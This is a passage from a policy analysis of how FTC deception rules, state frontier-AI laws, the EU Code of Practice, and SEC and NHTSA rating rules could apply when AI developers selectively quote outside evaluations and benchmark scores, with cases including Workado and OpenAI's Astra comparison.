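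The FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if the missing information was needed to keep something else from misleading consumers. It says some omissions are lawful even when consumers would have benefited from the information. A developer could probably lawfully leave an outside evaluator's safety finding out of a post about a model's price and speed. If the same post called the model the developer's safest yet, the developer might have to disclose the finding.

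The FTC judges whether a reading of an advertisement is reasonable by the audience it is aimed at. It would read an advertisement to doctors as a doctor would, so a table of scores for engineers gets more leeway than a slogan for the public. A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable people in that audience.

Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline. The FTC's example is an advertisement by Litton, a microwave oven seller, about a survey of independent service technicians. Litton disclosed in small type that the survey covered only agencies it had authorised. The FTC found the small type inadequate because this restriction changed who the headline was about. But it accepted small type for a much less important detail, that the technicians serviced Litton and at least one other brand. On this reasoning,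 a developer could put a model's temperature setting in a footnote, but not the fact that the score came from a model nobody can buy.

The FTC presumes that both express claims and information about safety, cost and performance are material. Its test is therefore close to the two-reader test for selective quotation. The main difference is that the FTC's test concerns customers. If a quotation misled only legislators about a model's risks, it would be hard to show that the quotation had affected anyone's purchase.

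The FTC (1984) also requires companies to have evidence for objective claims before making them. If a company advertises that "tests prove" something, it needs at least the level of support it claims. Later evidence can persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but it doesn't excuse a company that had none when it made the claim. A developer that reruns a test to see whether a score holds should therefore do so before announcing the score.

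The same appeals court considered a claim that left out the total number of dentists in *Bristol-Myers Co. v. Federal Trade Commission*, also in 1950. Bristol-Myers had advertised that "so many dentists" recommended massage with its Ipana toothpaste. Its evidence was a questionnaire that fewer than a fifth of the dentists surveyed had answered. Of the country's 66,000 dentists, 621 (0.9%) said they used Ipana themselves and 461 (0.7%) said they recommended it. The court agreed with the Commission that the advertisements were misleading.

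### Workado's 98%

The closest recent case concerns Workado, a small company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built or tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado took its figure of 98.3% from their published test results.

The figure was real, but it applied to academic writing. The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday text, and claimed that it worked on the output of other AI systems too. The students had also published results for non-academic text, and these were much worse:

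| Result in the students' tests | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text, non-academic | 74.5% |
| Share of non-academic AI text that the model caught | 53.2% |

Workado quoted an outside evaluation accurately but left out its scope. The FTC charged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it at the time. The FTC also said that Workado had wrongly described the model as trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, so the case isn't only about selective quotation.

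The FTC then misreported a result itself. Its April 2025 press release said the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content was just 53%. In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of AI text the model caught, and its best overall accuracy was 74.5%. If half the texts in that test were human-written and both figures came from the same run, the model correctly recognised about 96% of the human-written ones (twice 74.5, minus 53.2). The 53% matters for catching AI text, but a student who fears a false accusation should care more about the 96%, and would get far too bleak a picture from the press release.

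Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), so no court has ruled on the FTC's reasoning. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) lists nine provisions, none of which is a fine. Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detection products work, and must post a description of that evidence on the product's web page within a day of making the claim. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement. The order lasts 20 years, with some exceptions.

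That duty to describe the evidence would suit AI launch posts well. But the remedy came late, since Workado had stopped making the claims by June 2024, ten months before the FTC announced the settlement. OpenAI launched Astra about ten weeks after the first system card for its predecessor, so a model could easily be replaced before a case that slow was settled.

### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

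In 2026 the FTC began looking at much larger companies, and on September 30 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the investigation to scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. The FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

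The FTC opened the inquiry in the summer and is investigating possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by CBS and ABC. Neither broadcaster described the specific conduct under investigation. CBS reported that the FTC also planned to ask METR for information.

Nothing public shows that the FTC is examining how the companies quote outside evaluations. If it examines their safety assurances, METR's records could help it compare what an evaluator found with what customers read. The inquiry could equally concern only the incidents, and it may end without a case.

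### What the state AI laws cover

Three US states have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's main duties, bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their most powerful models pose or how they manage those risks. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Because the law covers misleading statements as well as false ones, a true but selective quotation can break it.

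The subject matter is narrow, however. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Meta's rating for a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download and xAI's chart of mathematics scores would fall outside that definition. A claim about biological weapons could fall inside it. No such law was in force when Anthropic reused a biology test for Claude 4 without repeating its earlier warning that the test was saturated. Today a prosecutor could at least ask whether a similar omission was materially misleading.

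The developer would have a defence if its statement was both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". An honest employee who carelessly leaves out an evaluator's main warning has acted in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably. This standard is still more forgiving than the FTC's test, under which a statement can be deceptive even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone.

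SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a report, by the time they release a model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as the report. The word "extent" suggests more than a yes-or-no answer, but the law doesn't require the developer to name the evaluators, report the evaluators' conclusions or disclose what they were allowed to publish. A developer could arguably comply by writing that one outside group had tested the model for ten days.

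The duty to summarise results covers only assessments made under the developer's own framework. METR wrote that its work on Claude Opus 5.5 was not meant to check any specific threshold, so Anthropic could argue that it had no duty to report METR's findings, although it did report them.

Developers can redact these reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those reasons allow, and keep the full version for five years. The duty to describe redactions covers only the developer's documents, so it doesn't help an evaluator whose contract forbids it to mention cuts.

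The New York State Senate copied the ban, the good-faith defence and the duty on outside evaluators almost word for word in its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Act's ban covers every frontier developer, but its penalty clause mentions only large ones, with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same pattern and adds outside audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

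| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Good-faith exception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. In New York, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer that could face it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators cut that bill's maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception while the bill was under discussion. In New York and Illinois, the attorney general enforces the law, and neither statute gives a misled customer or a misquoted evaluator a new right to sue.

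An attorney general also has to find out that a statement was misleading. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California will be able to enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right for quotations of unpublished work, where only the developer and evaluator know the full finding.

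Illinois's audits should help somewhat. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and that payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, so anyone can check one against the other. But the audit covers whether the developer follows its framework, so an auditor could find full compliance even if the launch post misquotes METR.

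### Who sees the evidence in Europe

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives a regulator better access to the original documents. The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign its safety chapter can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They must send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before they put a model with systemic risk on the market.

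The model report must include, or link to, any available reports from independent outside evaluators. Developers have to do this only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A developer also has to explain why it chose its outside evaluator or, if it used none, justify that decision.

An official at the AI Office can therefore often compare a developer's summary with the evaluator's own words, and might spot a selective quotation in a launch post that members of the public would miss. The public usually can't make this comparison, because the Code requires developers to publish a summarised version of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can also remove commercially sensitive material from the published version.

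The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to a formal request. "Incomplete" covers selective quotation, but only in what the developer tells the Commission. In consumer advertising, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, much like FTC policy, covers presentations that are likely to deceive even when the information is factually correct.

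### Rules made for quoted ratings

Regulators in finance and car safety have written rules specifically for companies that advertise someone else's rating of them.

Under US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, an investment adviser that quotes a third-party rating in an advertisement must state clearly and prominently who gave the rating, when, and what period it covers. The adviser must also disclose whether it paid anything in connection with getting or using the rating. If the rating is based on a survey, the adviser needs a reasonable basis for believing that unfavourable answers were as easy to give as favourable ones. The SEC also prohibits advertisements likely to lead people to a misleading inference, even from true statements.

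The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) crash-tests new cars in the United States and gives them up to five stars. Its guidelines ask advertisers not to describe a car with a high rating with words such as "safest". In October 2018 Tesla announced that its Model 3, which had earned five stars, had the lowest probability of injury of any car NHTSA had ever tested. Tesla calculated this from the agency's data.

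NHTSA objected that it doesn't rank five-star cars against each other. It also said its frontal test results can be compared only between cars within about 250 pounds of each other. In the test, a car hits a fixed barrier, which imitates a collision with a car of similar weight, so the result doesn't show how a light car would fare against a heavy one. The agency asked Tesla to stop and referred the matter to the FTC. Tesla replied that its statements were accurate and kept them up. The guidelines have no penalty of their own, so NHTSA could do little more.

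OpenAI's comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of both sets of rules. Neither applies to AI models, but a regulator could adapt them:

| Source of the rule | Condition | What OpenAI would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Identify the rater | Name ARC Prize |
| SEC | Give the date and period | Date both scores |
| SEC | Disclose payment | State any payment to ARC Prize in connection with the test |
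| SEC | Avoid misleading inferences | Say that the two scores came from different harnesses |
| NHTSA | Compare only cars of similar weight | Compare only scores from the same harness |
| NHTSA | Make no distinction that the rater doesn't make | Not present the score as proof of AGI, which ARC Prize declined to do |

The SEC's conditions about identity, dates and payment would allow Astra's misleading comparison. They better suit a case like Llama 4's LMArena rating, which soon went out of date. For Astra, the useful conditions are the SEC's general ban on misleading inferences and NHTSA's rule about weight. The weight rule is easier to apply because a developer can check whether two harnesses match without guessing what readers will infer.

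Materiality would be the hardest part of the FTC's test to meet in a case against this comparison. Astra's like-for-like score of 62.7% was still about eight times Sol's, so a customer who wanted the better model would have chosen Astra either way. The FTC could answer that it presumes express claims to be material, and that a customer deciding whether an upgrade was worth the price might care how large the gain was.

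### Objections to stricter rules

Lawyers tend to add warnings faster than they remove them, so developers could object that compulsory caveats would clutter every announcement until nobody read them. A rule could limit the clutter by requiring only the facts that change the comparison, which would add a few words to most claims. A fair version of the Astra claim, for example, is "62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol; 99.9% with our own harness". The other details could go on a linked page like the one Workado has to keep, and the Litton case shows that the FTC doesn't demand equal prominence for every detail.

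Liability might also discourage developers from saying anything. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, for instance in interviews. This is the most serious objection, because quoting part of an adverse finding is often better than never mentioning it. The FTC's test creates the same incentive, since a company that says nothing about safety has made no claim that an omission could make misleading.

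SB 53 reduces the problem for large developers by requiring them to publish their assessments at launch, so they can't stay entirely silent. The good-faith exception protects an honest employee who speaks carefully in an interview. But neither provision gives a company a reason to say more than the minimum, and a cautious legal department might well replace three candid pages about an outside evaluation with one safe sentence. Regulators could lower that risk by accepting that a developer has met its duty if it prints the evaluator's own summary in full.

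Finally, many customers are businesses that can test a model before they commit to it. The FTC gives this argument some weight, and looks more closely before bringing a case when a product is cheap, easy to judge and frequently bought. A company can try a new model on its own tasks in an afternoon for very little money, and will learn more from that than from a benchmark score. The argument is good for coding ability and writing style, but weak for rare failures, which may not appear in thousands of ordinary uses, and for tests as expensive as ARC Prize's runs of Astra. It fails for tests that need access customers can't buy, such as some of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol.
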